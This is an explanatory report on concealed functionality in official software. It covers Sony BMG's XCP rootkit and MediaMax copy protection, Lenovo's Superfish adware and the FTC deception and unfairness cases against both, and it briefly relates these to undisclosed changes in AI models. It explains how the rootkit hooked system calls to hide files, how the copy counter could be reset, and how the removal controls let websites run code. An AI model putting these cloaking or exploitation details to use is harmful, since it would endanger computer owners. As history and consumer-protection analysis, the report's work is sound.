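# Concealed functionality in official software: the Sony BMG rootkit, Lenovo's Superfish and undisclosed changes to AI models

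## What a genuine release does and does not tell a buyer

On October 31, 2005, Mark Russinovich, an independent Windows expert, published a blog post about hidden software he had found on one of his computers. He had traced it to a music CD from Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company. The disc had installed a copy-protection program called XCP and a second component that concealed it, according to *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, by the Princeton computer scientists Felten and Halderman. Sony BMG sold about 3 million CDs with XCP, according to the 2007 *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

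In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with a preinstalled program called VisualDiscovery, a customized version of advertising software from the company Superfish. When a shopper's cursor passed over a product on a website, the program showed pop-up ads for similar products. To do this, it intercepted traffic between the browser and every site the owner visited, including encrypted ones. Over 750,000 US consumers bought a laptop with the program, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Lenovo. Security researchers published the program's flaws on February 19, 2015, and Lenovo stopped shipping it at about the same time.

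The Sony BMG rootkit and Lenovo's Superfish are examples of concealed functionality, which is behavior that a vendor builds or bundles into a product without adequately disclosing it to users. Sony BMG settled with the FTC in 2007, and Lenovo settled with the agency and 32 state attorneys general in 2017 (FTC, 2017). The cases have become relevant again because an AI developer can also publish a model under its own name, through its official channel, with a change that users do not know about.

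### Authenticity and disclosure

A product is authentic if it came unaltered from the source named on it. A buyer who has confirmed this still doesn't know whether the source disclosed everything the product does.

There are reliable tools for checking authenticity. A sealed box helps with physical goods, and a publisher can sign files digitally. To sign a file, the publisher's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint and combines that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if a single character of the file has changed. The US Government Publishing Office signs its copies of federal statutes this way. On its copy of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the office attests only that nobody has altered the document since its release. The signature is valid even though a footnote in the document points out what is probably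 a wrong word in the original text.

Sony BMG's XCP discs were genuine, and the company had put the software on them deliberately, so they would have passed any test of origin. When a buyer put one into a Windows computer, a license agreement appeared with a request to install "a small proprietary software program" that would protect the audio files. This was true, but Felten and Halderman judged that the description could hardly cover the whole XCP system, which also hid itself and contacted a server over the internet. Jason Schultz, an attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* that the consent form mentioned the copy-protection program but did not specifically mention the software that hid it.

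In *More on Sony* (2005), a follow-up post that Microsoft now hosts, Russinovich wrote that the core issue was how much disclosure software should require. A signature cannot provide that disclosure, so a buyer who wants to know whether a program does more than its vendor has said must examine the program or rely on someone who has, and a program that hides itself is harder to examine.

### The computing terms

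An operating system, such as Windows, manages a computer's hardware and gives other programs a platform to run on. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) in the Sony BMG case defines it in roughly this way. Its core is the kernel, which has full control over the memory, the disks and the other hardware. Ordinary programs lack that control, so when a music player needs to open a file or list a folder's contents, it makes a system call, a request for the operating system to do the work and return the result. A driver is a program that operates a particular device, such as a CD drive, for the operating system. Many drivers run inside the kernel with the kernel's powers, so a bad driver can affect the whole machine.

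Most of what an ordinary program can find out about a computer therefore comes from system calls, and the same is true of much security software. A rootkit is software that exploits this to hide files, processes or settings from the operating system's normal tools. Felten and Halderman describe a common method on Windows, which keeps a table of where to find the code for each system function. The rootkit changes an entry in the table so that requests go to its own code, which can remove chosen names from a list before passing the list on. The files are still on the disk but no longer show up in the folder. Operating systems also hide some files to simplify the view for novices, which is harmless because an administrator can still see them, whereas a rootkit hides files from the administrator too. Intruders usually used rootkits to hide the evidence of a break-in. XCP did the same kind of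 hiding for the company that had sold the disc.

Digital rights management (DRM) is software that limits how a buyer can copy or play content. It is hard to apply to CDs because the music has to stay in a format that ordinary players can read. Both DRM systems on Sony BMG's discs, XCP from First 4 Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm, got around this by installing software on the buyer's computer to interfere when other programs tried to read the disc. A modified driver can do this by, for example, garbling the music as it is read.

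DRM does not have to be hidden, and the FTC treated DRM and its concealment as separate issues. When a member of the public urged the agency to prohibit DRM on Sony BMG's discs altogether, the FTC (2007) replied that the technology has legitimate copyright uses and that the agency had not charged the mere installation of DRM as an unfair practice. It had charged Sony BMG with unfairly installing vulnerable software without adequate notice or consent, and with unfairly hiding the software so that people could not remove it.

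Software companies usually seek consent through an end user license agreement (EULA), the terms a user must accept before using a program. As Halderman and Felten explain in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, the installer normally displays the agreement, which "in theory at least" informs the user of the software's general scope and purpose, and installation begins only if the user accepts. A user who declines should end up with no new software. Halderman and Felten add that most people do not expect a music CD to load software, so a buyer had little reason to be wary.

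The Lenovo case involves a different mechanism, the browser's check of a website's identity. A site whose address begins with https:// presents a digital certificate, which contains the site's name and public key and is signed by an organization that vouches for them. The browser follows that signature, often through one or more intermediate certificates, to a root certificate, which the computer already trusts to vouch for websites. If this chain is valid and the name matches, the browser opens an encrypted connection. Otherwise, it displays a warning. The FTC explained that an untrusted connection means that unknown parties could intercept the traffic, or that the site may not be the one the user meant to visit.

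The weak point is the list of trusted roots, because anyone who adds a root certificate to a computer and holds its secret key can create certificates that the browser will accept for any website. The original version of VisualDiscovery added such a root, which let it act as a man-in-the-middle, a program that intercepts traffic between two parties, reads it and passes it on. Owners of a genuine Lenovo laptop could therefore lose the ordinary way of telling a real website from a fake one.

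An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and some developers publish them as files for anyone to download. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or operator gives the model ahead of the user's messages, often without showing it to the user. A publisher can sign a file of weights like any other file, and the signature has the same limited meaning. It does not cover the system prompt, which is not part of the weights.

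### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 45) outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Deception and unfairness are separate grounds with separate tests, and the FTC used both against Sony BMG and against Lenovo.

The main account of deception is a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to a committee of the House of Representatives. Under it, the agency must first identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but does not have to show that anyone was misled. It judges this from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the target group if the seller targeted a particular group. A seller is not liable for every odd misreading. The statement quotes an earlier decision on the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.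 The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, and for omitted facts that the seller knew, or should have known, an ordinary consumer would need to evaluate the product. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but the FTC (2016) was still applying the same test more than thirty years later.

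In its statement, the FTC recognized that reasonable people often do not read everything a seller shows them, and that small type may not correct a misleading impression. If a seller makes first contact through a deceptive practice, telling the truth afterward may not undo the violation. This is awkward for any company that relies on a EULA, since the buyer of a boxed product typically sees the agreement only after paying.

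The other part concerns omissions, which are misleading when the seller leaves out a fact needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from giving a false impression. The FTC added that not all omissions are deceptive, even where the missing information would benefit consumers. The rule clearly covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what the seller leaves out. Its application is less clear for pure omissions, where nothing the seller said or implied makes the silence misleading, and these became a point of dispute in the Lenovo case.

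Congress defined unfairness in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its finding.

The wording closely follows a 1980 letter from the FTC to two senators, which still helps explain what each part means. Substantial injury is usually financial, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can qualify. Trivial and speculative harms do not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not. A small harm to a large number of people can be enough, and so can "a significant risk of concrete harm." That last phrase is important for security flaws, which may expose millions of computers before anybody exploits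 them. The FTC conceded that consumers can in some sense always avoid injury, for instance by hiring independent experts to test every product in advance, but thought this too expensive to expect of individuals. Weighing the injury against the benefits can favor the seller, since leaving out complex technical data may make it harder to choose well but also lower the price. The agency also considers the drawbacks of a remedy, such as extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

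Concealment bears most directly on whether a consumer could have avoided the harm. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) argues that Sony BMG's customers could not reasonably prevent the injury because they did not know that the DRM software existed or what harm it could do.

An unfairness charge can cover a harmful hidden function even if the seller made no relevant claim about the product, but it requires substantial injury. A deception charge requires no separate proof of injury because the FTC regards materiality and injury as the same concept, reasoning that buyers who would have chosen differently were worse off. A hidden function that damages nothing can therefore still be deceptive if it makes something the seller said or implied misleading and buyers would have cared.

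### What a settled case decides

An FTC complaint is a list of charges. The agency may issue one when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and that a proceeding would be in the public interest, which is a much lower standard than proof. The company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and then a federal court of appeals. Alternatively, it can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability and give up judicial review (FTC, 2025). The agency normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the consent order final.

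Sony BMG and Lenovo both settled with the FTC. Sony BMG admitted only the facts that gave the FTC jurisdiction, and the FTC recorded in the order that the company was not conceding any violation. The complaints are detailed, but they are one side's account, and no judge tested them at a hearing. For Sony BMG's discs there is also independent evidence, because Russinovich, Halderman and Felten analyzed the software themselves.

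A final consent order has the force of law for the future conduct of the company that signed it, and in 2017 each violation could cost up to $40,654, according to the FTC. Sony BMG's order runs until at least June 28, 2027. A judge in a later case against another company does not have to follow a consent order, because no court ruled on the facts or on the meaning of the law.

The statute treats settled and contested cases differently. If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order to stop a practice, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. In 1994 Congress excluded settlements from that provision by inserting the words "other than a consent order". A software publisher that copied Sony BMG's conduct today would therefore not owe penalties based on the Sony BMG order, and the FTC would have to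 bring and prove a new case.

The orders show other companies how the commissioners at the time interpreted Section 5, though later commissioners may interpret it differently. The FTC reported that commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the Sony BMG settlement and 2–0 in the Lenovo case.

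## How Sony BMG's copy-protection software worked and hid itself

Sony BMG licensed its two copy-protection systems, MediaMax from SunnComm in Arizona and XCP from First 4 Internet in Britain. A predecessor of Sony BMG started selling discs with MediaMax 3.0 in 2003. Sony BMG introduced MediaMax 5.0 in January 2005 and XCP that April, according to the FTC's 2007 complaint, *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment*.

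Earlier systems had used passive protection, which changes the layout of the data on a disc and is meant to confuse computers but not CD players. Halderman and Felten explain that these discs were easy to copy on some computers and impossible to play on some CD players. XCP and MediaMax relied mainly on active protection, which is software installed on the buyer's computer. The vendor therefore had to get its software running before the buyer copied anything, and then keep the buyer from removing it.

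Neither system could keep music off file-sharing networks, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone. Halderman and Felten believe that industry decision makers knew this and were trying to limit local copying, such as burning a disc for a friend or moving songs to a portable player.

### Inserting an XCP disc

Russinovich's disc was *Get Right with the Man* by the Van Zant brothers. In his October 31 post, which Hettinga (2005) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, he wrote that he had bought it on Amazon without noticing the page's mention of copy protection. According to Mulligan and Perzanowski's (2007) law review article, *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, the packaging of Sony BMG's protected discs had a "Content Protected" logo on the spine and a small grid of system requirements on the back. Many discs also had a statement about protection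 software, but Halderman and Felten found the statements confusing and the print tiny. None of it made explicit that software would run as soon as the buyer inserted the disc.

The software could do so because of autorun, a Windows feature that looked for a file of commands on any newly inserted disc and carried them out. Software makers commonly used autorun to show a menu, but it would run any program the disc specified. It was on by default, though a user could block it by holding the Shift key while inserting the disc. Mac OS X and Linux had no such feature, and XCP included no code for them.

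On an XCP disc, autorun started an installer that displayed the license agreement. The agreement appeared in a small window that showed a few lines at a time, and users could not print it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006). Mulligan and Perzanowski report that its terms limited Sony BMG's liability to $5 and let the company use back doors in the software to enforce its rights without notice. The agreement did not mention the cloak, the lack of an uninstaller or the player's internet connection. Buyers who disliked the terms usually could not get a refund, because major music retailers typically refused opened CDs.

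While the agreement was on the screen, the user could switch to another program and copy the music. The installer therefore kept comparing the names of all running programs with a built-in list of nearly 200 copying applications. If it found a match, it replaced the agreement with a warning and started a 30-second countdown. If the program was still running when the countdown ended, the installer ejected the disc and quit. Because the installer checked only names, a user could get around it by renaming the copying program. Sony BMG also could not update the list on discs it had already sold.

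XCP also had a mild form of passive protection. A CD that combines music with computer files normally has a single data track after the music, and Windows presents it to other programs as a music CD. First 4 Internet added a second data track, which made Windows treat the disc as data only. iTunes and Windows Media Player therefore could not access the songs, even if the user had blocked autorun. The data tracks were near the outer edge of the disc, and a user could make it work as an ordinary CD by covering that edge with tape or felt-tip ink.

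If the user declined the agreement, the installer ejected the disc and installed nothing. If the user accepted, it added two filter drivers, crater.sys and cor.sys. A filter driver sits between programs and a device's ordinary driver, where it can read and change the requests that pass through. These two attached to the CD drive and to the channel that connects it to the rest of the computer. They checked every disc the user inserted, and if another program tried to read the music on an XCP disc, they returned random noise instead. Accepting the agreement for one album therefore restricted every other XCP album on that computer.

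The filter drivers also made XCP risky to remove. Windows will not start a device if a filter driver listed for it is missing. When Russinovich deleted XCP's files by hand, his CD drive stopped working. It worked again only after he removed the drivers' entries from the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

### The player and the copy counter

After installation, the user could play the disc with its own player, which read the music through a back door in XCP's protection. It let the user listen to the album, view extras such as lyrics and burn up to three copies. The copies had the same protection as the original, and the user could not copy them again. The player could also save songs to the hard disk as Windows Media files that worked only on that computer and on compatible portable players.

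Apple's iPod, by far the most popular portable player, was not compatible. Sony BMG blamed Apple for this, but it gave any customer who filled in a web form instructions for getting around its own protection. The customer had to save the songs as Windows Media files, burn those to a blank CD and copy that CD into iTunes.

The three-copy limit worked without a server, so the player had to store the number of remaining copies on the user's own computer. It kept the number in a file named $sys$parking, under a simple cipher. During installation, XCP chose a random string of bits, the pad, and it combined the pad with each record by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If x is the true count and p is the matching part of the pad, the file contains x ⊕ p. To change the count from x to y, a user could combine the stored value with x ⊕ y:

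(x ⊕ p) ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y ⊕ p

The two x's cancel, leaving a correctly enciphered y, and the user never needs to know p. Suppose one copy remains (01 in binary), the user wants three (11), and the pad bits are 10. The file then contains 11. The user combines this with 01 ⊕ 11, which is 10, and stores the result, 01. When the player applies the pad to 01, it gets 11 and allows three more copies.

Halderman and Felten also describe an easier attack, in which the user saves a copy of the file before burning a disc and restores it afterward. Both methods require the user to find the file, which XCP's cloak hid along with the registry key that held the pad. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006), the rootkit was originally meant to hide the software that enforced the three-copy limit.

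### How the cloak worked

The cloak was a separate kernel driver, aries.sys, which Windows loaded early each time the computer started. The driver changed entries in Windows' table of system functions, called the system service table, so that four calls went to its own code:

- NtQueryDirectoryFile, which lists the contents of a folder
- NtCreateFile, which opens or creates a file
- NtQuerySystemInformation, which reports on the state of the system, including the running processes
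- NtEnumerateKey, which lists registry keys

After that, when Windows Explorer, the Windows file browser, called the kernel to list a folder, the kernel ran XCP's function instead of its own. XCP's function first checked the calling program's name. If that name began with $sys$, as the names of several XCP processes did, the function returned the full list. For every other program, it removed each name that began with $sys$ before returning the list. Explorer then displayed the shortened list as if it were complete.

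Russinovich tested the rule by making a copy of Notepad, the basic text editor in Windows, and naming it $sys$notepad.exe. The copy vanished from view. If a user had a folder containing letter.txt and notepad.exe, and renamed the editor $sys$notepad.exe, Explorer would then show only letter.txt. The editor would still be on the disk, and if it was running, it would also be missing from the list of processes.

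The cloak removed names from lists but did not block access to the items it hid. Russinovich could still enter XCP's hidden folder by typing its name at a command prompt, and when he disabled the driver and restarted the computer, everything it had hidden reappeared.

The driver checked only for the prefix, not whether a file belonged to XCP, so anyone who knew the prefix could hide their own program. This was useful to attackers because installing a rootkit takes administrator or similar rights, which XCP had already obtained from the buyer. A malicious program without those rights could adopt the prefix and become invisible even to the computer's administrator. The redirected calls would also return accurate results to it, since its own name would begin with $sys$. At least two Trojan horses, malicious programs that pose as harmless ones, used the driver to hide after Russinovich made it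 public. Someone also found a way to use it against the anti-cheating software in the online game World of Warcraft, according to the follow-up post that Microsoft hosts.

The driver also made Windows less stable, because its functions checked their inputs less carefully than the originals. In a further post, which Microsoft (2005) also hosts, Russinovich described sending random invalid data to the system calls. A standard Windows computer returned error codes, while one with aries.sys crashed. Halderman and Felten confirmed the weakness but did not think an attacker could use it to run code. Nothing showed the owner that such a crash was connected with a music CD.

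First 4 Internet gave parts of XCP misleading names. One of the hidden processes ran a service called "Plug and Play Device Manager," and the cloaking driver was called "Network Control Manager." XCP had no entry in Add or Remove Programs, the usual place to uninstall software. But most of the hidden files contained First 4 Internet's name, which helped Russinovich trace them to the CD. He found that the hidden process used one to two percent of the processor's time even with the player closed. Every two seconds, it checked the file behind each running program.

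### MediaMax and the declined agreement

MediaMax had no rootkit. Its copy-blocking driver, sbcphid.sys, was visible to anyone who knew where to look, and a user could disable it with one command and then delete the file. The problem was that SunnComm's installer put the driver on the computer before asking the user's permission.

SunnComm's MediaMax had to protect the music during the same interval in which XCP checked for copying programs. So Autorun started an installer that copied the MediaMax driver to the hard disk and ran it before displaying the license agreement. The driver distorted the music that other programs read from the disc, making it sound as if the disc were badly scratched. Version 5.0 also installed parts of its player before the agreement appeared. Halderman and Felten put these at almost 12 megabytes, while the California Attorney General counted 13 files totaling 15.8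 megabytes.

Sony BMG used the same license agreement for XCP and MediaMax. Under the agreement, the CD would install the software "as soon as you have agreed" to the terms. In *Sony Shipping Spyware from SunnComm, Too*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Halderman pointed out that this was untrue of MediaMax. He also objected to the agreement's description of the software as protecting the audio files on "the CD," because the driver restricted every MediaMax disc the user played, including those from other labels. The driver recognized these discs by an inaudible mark in the music.

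When a user declined the agreement, the driver kept running until the computer shut down, and its file stayed on the disk. Halderman at first believed that a refusal at least stopped the driver from starting again. He had begun each of his tests with a fresh installation of Windows, however, and a reader of the blog reported a different result from repeated use. After further tests, Halderman listed three sequences in which the driver could become permanently active even if the user declined every time, in Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005):

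- The user inserts a version 3.0 disc and later a version 5.0 disc.
- The user inserts a version 5.0 disc and later a version 3.0 disc.
- The user inserts a version 5.0 disc, restarts the computer and later inserts the same disc or another one with version 5.0.

The steps could be weeks or months apart, so anyone who regularly played CDs on a computer was likely to complete one of the sequences. Halderman and Felten connect the behavior to a routine that was apparently meant to upgrade older copies of the driver. SunnComm may not have tested these cases, or it may have known the result and accepted it. Halderman and Felten regard the initial installation as clearly deliberate, so poor testing cannot explain it.

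Version 5.0 also had a security flaw, which Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of the security firm iSEC Partners discovered. Windows can restrict which accounts may change a file, but MediaMax's installer let every account change the programs in its folder. On a family computer, a child with a limited account could replace one of these programs with a malicious one. When a parent with administrator rights later played a MediaMax disc, Windows would run the replacement with the parent's rights. This is known as privilege escalation. Because the player required administrator or similar rights to run, an attacker could expect almost complete control of the machine.

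Halderman and Felten found a variation that worked even if nobody had accepted the agreement. MediaMax installed some files in advance, including a code library called MediaMax.dll. Whenever someone inserted a MediaMax disc, the installer loaded this file to check its version, and loading it could run code inside it. An attacker who had altered the file only had to wait for the next disc. Correcting the folder's permissions by hand protected an owner only until MediaMax next ran and reset them. People who had declined the agreement had little reason to look for the flaw, since they would have assumed that MediaMax was not installed.

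### What the players sent to servers

The players also made internet connections that neither the packaging nor the license agreement disclosed. Russinovich recorded the XCP player's network traffic and saw it send a Sony website an ID number, 668, which he took to be the album's. Halderman recorded the MediaMax player's traffic and saw it send a SunnComm server a 32-character album code and the computer's versions of Windows and Internet Explorer. Each request also revealed an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The FTC alleged that the servers also recorded the date and time.

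The player contacted the server to fetch pictures of the artist, and sometimes promotional messages, for a banner. SunnComm marketed its version to record labels as a way to show advertisements that the labels could change at any time. In Halderman's test the server returned only an error message, although it could still have logged the request. The California Attorney General said the banner had no technical connection with copy protection, and found it on all the XCP titles but on only six of the 27 titles with MediaMax 5.0.

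The companies had denied collecting such data. The license agreement ruled out using the software to collect personal information, and SunnComm promised on its website that it never collected information about users or their computers without consent. After Russinovich published his trace, First 4 Internet replied that communication was one-way and that "No information is ever fed back or collected about the consumer." Russinovich answered that this was false, because the request itself let Sony BMG record which disc someone was playing, when, and from which address.

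The promise about personal information is harder to judge. According to the California Attorney General, the address that reached the server generally belonged to the internet provider's equipment, though it could be the user's own. Halderman noted that SunnComm could have compiled a listening history for anyone with a fixed address, and that at some institutions, including Princeton, the address was enough to find the person's name. Russinovich doubted that Sony BMG was tracking anyone, and Halderman said outsiders could not know what SunnComm did with the data.

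### How many discs there were

Published figures for the number of discs differ widely, mainly because some cover discs made or shipped and others cover only discs sold. The earliest figures below come from an Associated Press story published the week of the XCP recall in November 2005.

| Source | XCP | MediaMax |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 4.7 million made, 2.1 million sold | no figure |
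| Halderman and Felten | more than 4.7 million deployed | over 20 million deployed |
| California Attorney General | about 6.6 million made, about 3 million sold | more than 6 million made (5.0 only) |
| FTC | about 3 million sold | 8.4 million (3.0) and 5.7 million (5.0) sold |
| Mulligan and Perzanowski | 4.7 million recalled, about 2.6 million of them unsold | 20 million distributed |

The XCP figures from the time of the recall are consistent, with 4.7 million discs produced, 2.6 million unsold and 2.1 million sold. The two government complaints put sales at about 3 million, and California's figure for production is also higher. None of the sources explains the increase. The government figures are probably more reliable because they followed investigations of the company, whereas Halderman and Felten took theirs from a 2005 class-action complaint.

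The FTC's two figures for MediaMax add up to 14.1 million discs sold, about 6 million fewer than the 20 million Sony BMG is said to have distributed. If both numbers are right, most of the unsold discs must have had version 3.0, because sales of version 5.0 were close to the number made.

According to the FTC, Sony BMG sold about 17 million discs with one of the systems, and roughly one in six of them had the rootkit. The number of affected computers is less certain, because the discs played normally in a stereo and one person could own several. Mulligan and Perzanowski cite press estimates of up to two million users with the rootkit, and a survey that found at least one installation on each of more than half a million networks.

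### Why a small vendor took risks that a label would not

Halderman and Felten trace many of these design choices to a difference in incentives between the record label and its vendors. Both wanted the product to be valuable to the label, since that value determined what the vendor could charge. But Sony BMG had a well-known brand and a lot of money to lose if the software harmed its customers. SunnComm and First 4 Internet were start-ups with few assets and little reputation. They already faced a high chance of failure, so one more risk mattered less to them.

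The vendors also had a reason of their own to get onto as many computers as possible. Once MediaMax was on a computer, it could control MediaMax discs from any label, so each new installation made SunnComm's product more attractive to other record companies. Halderman and Felten call this platform building. A vendor with that goal gains by installing software without consent and loses whenever someone removes it, which fits both MediaMax's early installation and the lack of uninstallers on Sony BMG's discs. (The tools that the vendors later supplied had serious flaws of their own.)

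Halderman and Felten think that Sony BMG probably did not fully understand the technology, which left the vendors room to act against the label's interests. A label that did understand it could have insisted on safer software. Halderman and Felten infer this from how the software behaved. Their account is supported by the fact that two separate vendors adopted spyware tactics for the same label, which the researchers consider unlikely to be a coincidence.

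Halderman and Felten acknowledge that the label, too, stood to gain from aggressive software. It could show advertisements in the player or charge extra for moving songs to a portable device. Parts of Sony also sold portable players that competed with Apple's, so Sony BMG had a motive to inconvenience iPod owners.

Mulligan and Perzanowski object to treating Sony BMG as a "hapless licensee" of other companies' bad software, because this diverts attention from whatever failed inside the company. They argue that Sony BMG undervalued security and privacy even on the most charitable reading of its decisions. The other three major labels had also used XCP, though only on certain pre-release material. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for MediaMax than for XCP, whose rootkit was secret. Halderman had described the MediaMax driver in a technical analysis published in 2003, more than a year before Sony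 BMG released version 5.0.

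## Discovery, failed removal tools and recall

Sony BMG knew about XCP's rootkit at least four weeks before the public did. F-Secure, a security company in Helsinki, contacted the label about it on October 4, 2005, according to Mulligan and Perzanowski.

F-Secure had heard about the software from John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer repair business in Manhattan. That summer Guarino kept finding the same oddly named files on his customers' computers. When he deleted them, the CD drive stopped working, and he usually had to reinstall Windows. On September 30 he found the files on his own computer and traced them to a Sony BMG album he had bought the day before. He emailed his logs to F-Secure, whose researchers confirmed his suspicion and, over the next two weeks, realized that the software could hide a virus as easily as it hid copy protection, MIT Technology Review reports.

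The companies disagree about when F-Secure explained that danger. Mikko Hyppönen, F-Secure's chief research officer, said it did so on October 7 and that the label "did nothing concrete" until the story reached the front page of USA Today. A Sony BMG insider said F-Secure did not raise security until mid-October. Both accounts appear in IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*. MIT Technology Review dates even the first contact to October 17, which would still have given the label two weeks' notice before the rootkit became public. Thomas Hesse, president of Sony BMG's global digital business, later called the alert a "routine matter."

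Sony BMG asked F-Secure to work with First 4 Internet, XCP's developer. Santeri Kangas, F-Secure's research director, thought the only solution was to stop using that version of XCP. First 4 Internet instead planned to release a version without the rootkit in 2006 and to give an uninstaller to customers who asked for one. F-Secure had a public report ready but held it back until the uninstaller was available, as security companies usually do. It also worried about alerting virus writers.

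Sony BMG officials told BusinessWeek that they had acted as fast as they could and had expected to announce the problem and a patch together, according to an extract that pdschmid posted in *Sony Warned Weeks Ahead of Rootkit Flap* on the news site Slashdot. That would explain why the label didn't disclose the problem sooner, but not why it kept selling the discs. On November 1, four weeks after F-Secure first contacted it, Sony BMG released a new Trey Anastasio album with XCP on it.

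### How Russinovich found the software

Russinovich knew nothing of these talks. He and a colleague, Bryce Cogswell, had written a program called RootkitRevealer, and in late October he was testing it on his own computers.

A rootkit like XCP falsifies the information that Windows gives to other programs, so a detector needs a second source. RootkitRevealer requests a list of files from Windows, then reads the disk's own index directly, without using the system calls that a rootkit intercepts, and reports any differences. If Windows lists 40 files in a folder and the index shows 43, something may be hiding three of them. RootkitRevealer checks the registry in the same way. F-Secure's detector, BlackLight, had also found more files than Windows Explorer displayed. According to a post on F-Secure's blog, *Most people don't even know what a rootkit is* (Mikko, 2010), most antivirus programs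 at the time could not scan the hidden files.

A difference between the lists does not prove that a rootkit is present, because a program might create a file between the two readings. Russinovich's scan showed a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. He would have suspected a bug in RootkitRevealer if their names had not looked so suspicious. He then used a debugger to inspect Windows' table of system functions. Every entry should point to an address inside the kernel, but several pointed to aries.sys, the cloaking driver.

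Russinovich and Cogswell had pioneered the method on Windows in 1996 for a tool that monitors the registry. They had published their code, and someone had used it in a sample rootkit. In *Inside Sony's Rootkit*, Russinovich (2005) concluded from the structure of aries.sys that First 4 Internet had probably adapted that sample.

Russinovich searched the web for First 4 Internet, the name in the hidden files, and found an article about the company's copy-protection deals with record labels. He then remembered the Van Zant CD. To confirm the connection, he played the disc and saw one of the hidden processes use more processor time when he pressed play. He also recorded the player and that process exchanging data, according to the copy of his post that Hettinga forwarded.

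Russinovich published his findings on October 31 without contacting Sony BMG first. Within a day, his post had hundreds of comments and Slashdot had picked up the story.

### The first replies and the first Trojans

Sony BMG confirmed the next day that its discs used rootkit-style features. A spokesperson described them as a "speed bump" for people who tried to make more than three copies, according to eWeek's *Sony DRM Uses Rootkit Techniques* (2005). First 4 Internet said nobody had complained about the software. Princeton CITP replied on its blog that Amazon's customer reviews contained plenty of complaints.

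By November 2 the companies had released a patch to remove the cloak. On the download page they denied that the cloak posed any "potential security vulnerabilities." The patch was about 3.5 megabytes, large for such a simple task, because it also installed newer versions of the copy-protection files. The companies did not mention these updates on the page until Russinovich pointed them out.

He also warned that the patch could crash Windows, because it unloaded the cloaking driver while the computer was running. First 4 Internet called this "pure conjecture." In a reply that Microsoft hosts, Russinovich set out how it could happen:

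1. A program calls one of the redirected functions and begins to run the driver's code.
2. Windows pauses the program after a few instructions, as it constantly does to share the processor.
3. The patch unloads the driver.
4. The program resumes at an address where the driver's code no longer exists, and Windows crashes.

Russinovich acknowledged that the chance was small. The patch could have avoided it by leaving the driver in place until the next restart.

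On November 4 Hesse told National Public Radio (NPR) that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care. At a conference on piracy six days later, Stewart Baker of the Department of Homeland Security reminded copyright owners that "it's your intellectual property; it's not your computer."

Nine days after Russinovich's post, F-Secure began seeing malicious programs that used XCP's cloak. The best documented is a Trojan that security companies named Ryknos, Breplibot or Stinx-E. It arrived in spam email and connected the computer to a chat channel, through which an attacker could download, delete and run files. It did not spread far. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the publicity and the antivirus companies' quick response probably discouraged other attackers.

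Russinovich thought the press had exaggerated this danger because a virus could bring its own rootkit, though only a virus with the rights to install one could do this. He was more concerned that owners could not update or remove software they didn't know they had, so any flaw in it would be permanent.

### Removal tools that opened new holes

At first, owners who found XCP had no safe way to remove it. Deleting its files disabled the CD drive and in some cases could stop Windows from starting, according to Halderman and Felten. Even an administrator could not normally change the registry entries responsible. Most of the drivers also loaded in Safe Mode, the reduced version of Windows used for repairs. F-Secure's BlackLight could detect XCP, but the company advised customers to ask Sony BMG for instructions rather than remove it with F-Secure's products.

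To get Sony BMG's uninstaller, a customer had to:

1. Fill in an online form with personal information.
2. Wait a few days for an email.
3. Fill in another form and install some software.
4. Wait a few more days for another email.
5. Follow a link in that email.

The uninstaller worked only for a limited time and only on the computer where the customer had filled in the second form. If someone later reinstalled the software by playing an XCP disc, the customer had to start again. Russinovich suspected that Sony BMG hoped people would give up, a strategy he had seen in adware. Halderman and Felten also think the procedure was a deterrent. They add that customizing each copy took extra work, so the vendor must have gained something from it, such as control over who could remove the software.

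After more complaints, Sony BMG announced unrestricted uninstallers for both XCP and MediaMax. Each vendor built its uninstaller as an ActiveX control, a small program that a web page can install and operate through Internet Explorer. Once a control is installed, other web pages may be able to operate it too.

XCP's control, CodeSupport.ocx, was already part of the earlier procedure. Matti Nikki, a Finnish computer science student who used the name Muzzy, noticed that it stayed on the computer after the removal. Any website could give it commands, including one that restarted the machine. Halderman and Felten then found that two of its commands accepted a web address, downloaded a file from there and ran the code inside. The control did not check who had supplied the address or the file. The only obstacle to an attacker was the file's unusual format, which they worked out by disassembling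 the control. They built a test page that ran their own harmless code on a visitor's computer without any security warning.

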